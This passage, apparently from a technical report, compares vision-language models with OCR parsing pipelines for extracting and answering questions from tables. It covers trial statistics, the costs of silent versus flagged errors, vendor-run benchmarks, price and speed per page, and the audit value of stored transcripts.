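A few scoring mistakes could also change the conclusion. If two of the VLM's 38 wins were mistakes, the interval would include zero. Huang and colleagues used a language model to grade answers, and it agreed with people about 96% of the time. At that rate, about 16 of 400 grades would be wrong, as many as the difference between the systems. A person should therefore check the 60 questions on which the systems' scores differ.

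The calculation also treats the questions as independent, but each table supplied two, and the pipeline may get both wrong if the table is hard for it. Miller shows how to account for such groups, and found that doing so made the standard error up to three times as large on one reading test. Here, a 6% increase in the standard error would bring zero into the interval.

With 1,600 questions and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 2.1–5.9 points, which clearly favours the VLM on accuracy. If the true difference is 4 points, a new trial with 400 questions would have only about a 55% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 730 questions, preferably from new tables.

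If both systems cost the same and make equally harmful errors, it is reasonable to choose the VLM now without testing more questions. But if the company would have to replace a working pipeline, the size of the gain matters, and this trial can't establish whether it is one extra right answer in 500 or one in 13.

### When the less accurate system is the better choice

Accuracy treats all wrong answers alike, but a silent error usually costs more than one that the system flags. Suppose the same trial also applied the rules for sending cases to a person:

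| | VLM | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 330 | 290 |
| Right but sent to a person | 8 | 32 |
| Wrong and sent to a person | 12 | 48 |
| Wrong and accepted (silent) | 50 | 30 |

The VLM is still more accurate, but it makes 20 more silent errors. The pipeline needs 60 more reviews, partly because its checks also flag 32 correct answers. At $2 per review, the extra reviews cost $120, so the pipeline is cheaper overall if a silent error costs more than $6.

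For someone browsing old reports, a wrong figure may cost less than that. If a silent error costs $1, errors and reviews for the 400 questions cost $90 with the VLM and $190 with the pipeline. For payments or published accounts, a silent error could easily cost $50, which raises the totals to $2,540 with the VLM and $1,660 with the pipeline.

These numbers are invented, and in a real trial the VLM could be the one with fewer silent errors. In published results, too, the system with the higher overall score can make more serious errors. Doulcet and colleagues report that the parser LlamaParse in its Agentic mode scored slightly higher overall than Claude Opus 5.5 (86.0 against 85.7) but made 1.92 critical errors per page, compared with 0.75. Those counts cover text, charts and forms as well as tables.

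### Cost and speed per page

Benchmarks can help a reader choose which systems to include in a trial, but companies that sell parsers write some of the main ones. *ParseBench* comes from LlamaIndex, which sells the top-scoring parser, LlamaParse. In April 2026, LlamaParse Agentic scored 84.9% overall and Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.0%, but on tables alone they scored 90.7% and 89.9%. Most of the overall lead came from charts, formatting and locating text on the page, which may not matter to someone who needs only tables.

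The table score averages GriTS with a new measure that treats each row as a record and each column header as a field name. In the profit table, losing the parentheses that mark 27 as negative makes one of 16 cells wrong, so the new measure gives 93.8%. Swapping the headers 2023 and 2024 makes eight cells wrong and lowers it to 50%, while moving whole columns with their headers doesn't change it. The new measure therefore suits question answering better than TEDS does, though losing one negative sign still lowers the score only slightly.

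Doulcet and colleagues, also at LlamaIndex, published newer figures in November 2026. These are some of their table scores, with the average cost of transcribing 1,000 pages of all kinds:

| System | Type | Table score | Cost per 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | Parser | 94.6 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | VLM | 94.1 | $65 |
| Gemini 4 argon (low reasoning) | VLM | 92.8 | $27 |
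| GPT-6.1 terra (low reasoning) | VLM | 92.2 | $12 |
| Datalab (Balanced) | Parser | 89.5 | $4 |
| Muse Ember 1.0 (low reasoning) | VLM | 89.0 | $2 |
| Reducto (r-1-mini) | Parser | 86.1 | $1 |
| Azure Document Intelligence | Parser | 77.6 | $10 |

Price is a poor guide to quality here, since Azure costs more than three systems that score much higher. The price differences are also small compared with the cost of mistakes. The most expensive system costs $64 more per 1,000 pages than the cheapest, little more than a single $50 error.

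*RealDocBench* comes from Extend, another company that sells parsers. Extend's own product scored highest, with 96.0% of fields correct, compared with 92.2% for LlamaParse Agentic. In LlamaIndex's November test, Extend's highest-placed product came fifth among the parsers. Both companies released their data and scoring code, so others can check the results, but each chose the pages and scoring rules for its own test.

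Speed is harder to compare. On a one-page document, Joshi and colleagues measured 4.7 seconds for AWS Textract, 6.5 for Azure, 13.7 for Extend's leading product, 18.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 37.2 for Reducto's standard mode. LlamaParse Agentic took 23.7 seconds in this test but a median of 6.5 seconds in LlamaIndex's own test on pages with charts. The pages and test conditions differed, so a buyer should time the systems on typical pages at a typical load.

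A company can also run a parser on its own hardware. *OCRia-nano-1* (2026) reports that OCRia-1, a VLM parser, processes 2 to 10 pages per second on one B200, a powerful graphics processor. Small OCR pipelines are fast even on ordinary processors, but they usually output lines of text with positions, so rebuilding tables would take a separate step.

All these figures are for making transcripts. Huang and colleagues measured a cost of $0.0017 per question when Gemini 3 Flash, with minimal reasoning, answered directly from the image, and it got 40.5% of the questions right. If a transcript costs $0.004 and each answer from it costs $0.0007, the pipeline is cheaper when there are five or more questions about the same page.

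### What a stored transcript offers

A pipeline's transcript remains useful after the first answer. The company can search it for every table that mentions Repair, load the figures into a spreadsheet, or use a different language model to answer new questions from it years later. A VLM that answers directly produces only the answers, so finding every table that mentions Repair would mean processing all the images again.

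A transcript also helps an auditor if the system records where each figure was on the page. Lonkar recommends showing reviewers each figure's printed text, location, row and column, interpreted value and the results of any checks. For Repair's loss, reviewers would see a crop showing "(27)", the labels Repair and 2023, and the value −27.

Jin and colleagues add the reasons for accepting or rejecting each value, such as a disagreement between two VLMs. They argue that banks need this because auditors often won't accept an automated approval that nobody can explain.

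VLMs can provide some of this too. When Doulcet and colleagues tested how well systems link content to its place on the page, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.2 and LlamaParse Agentic 88.3, but GPT-6.1 terra scored only 51.9. A company that prefers a VLM's answers can also have it write a transcript for the archive, at extra cost.

Storing a transcript also preserves its errors, so the company should keep the original image. Someone can then correct a misread figure in the transcript once, and all later questions will use the corrected figure.
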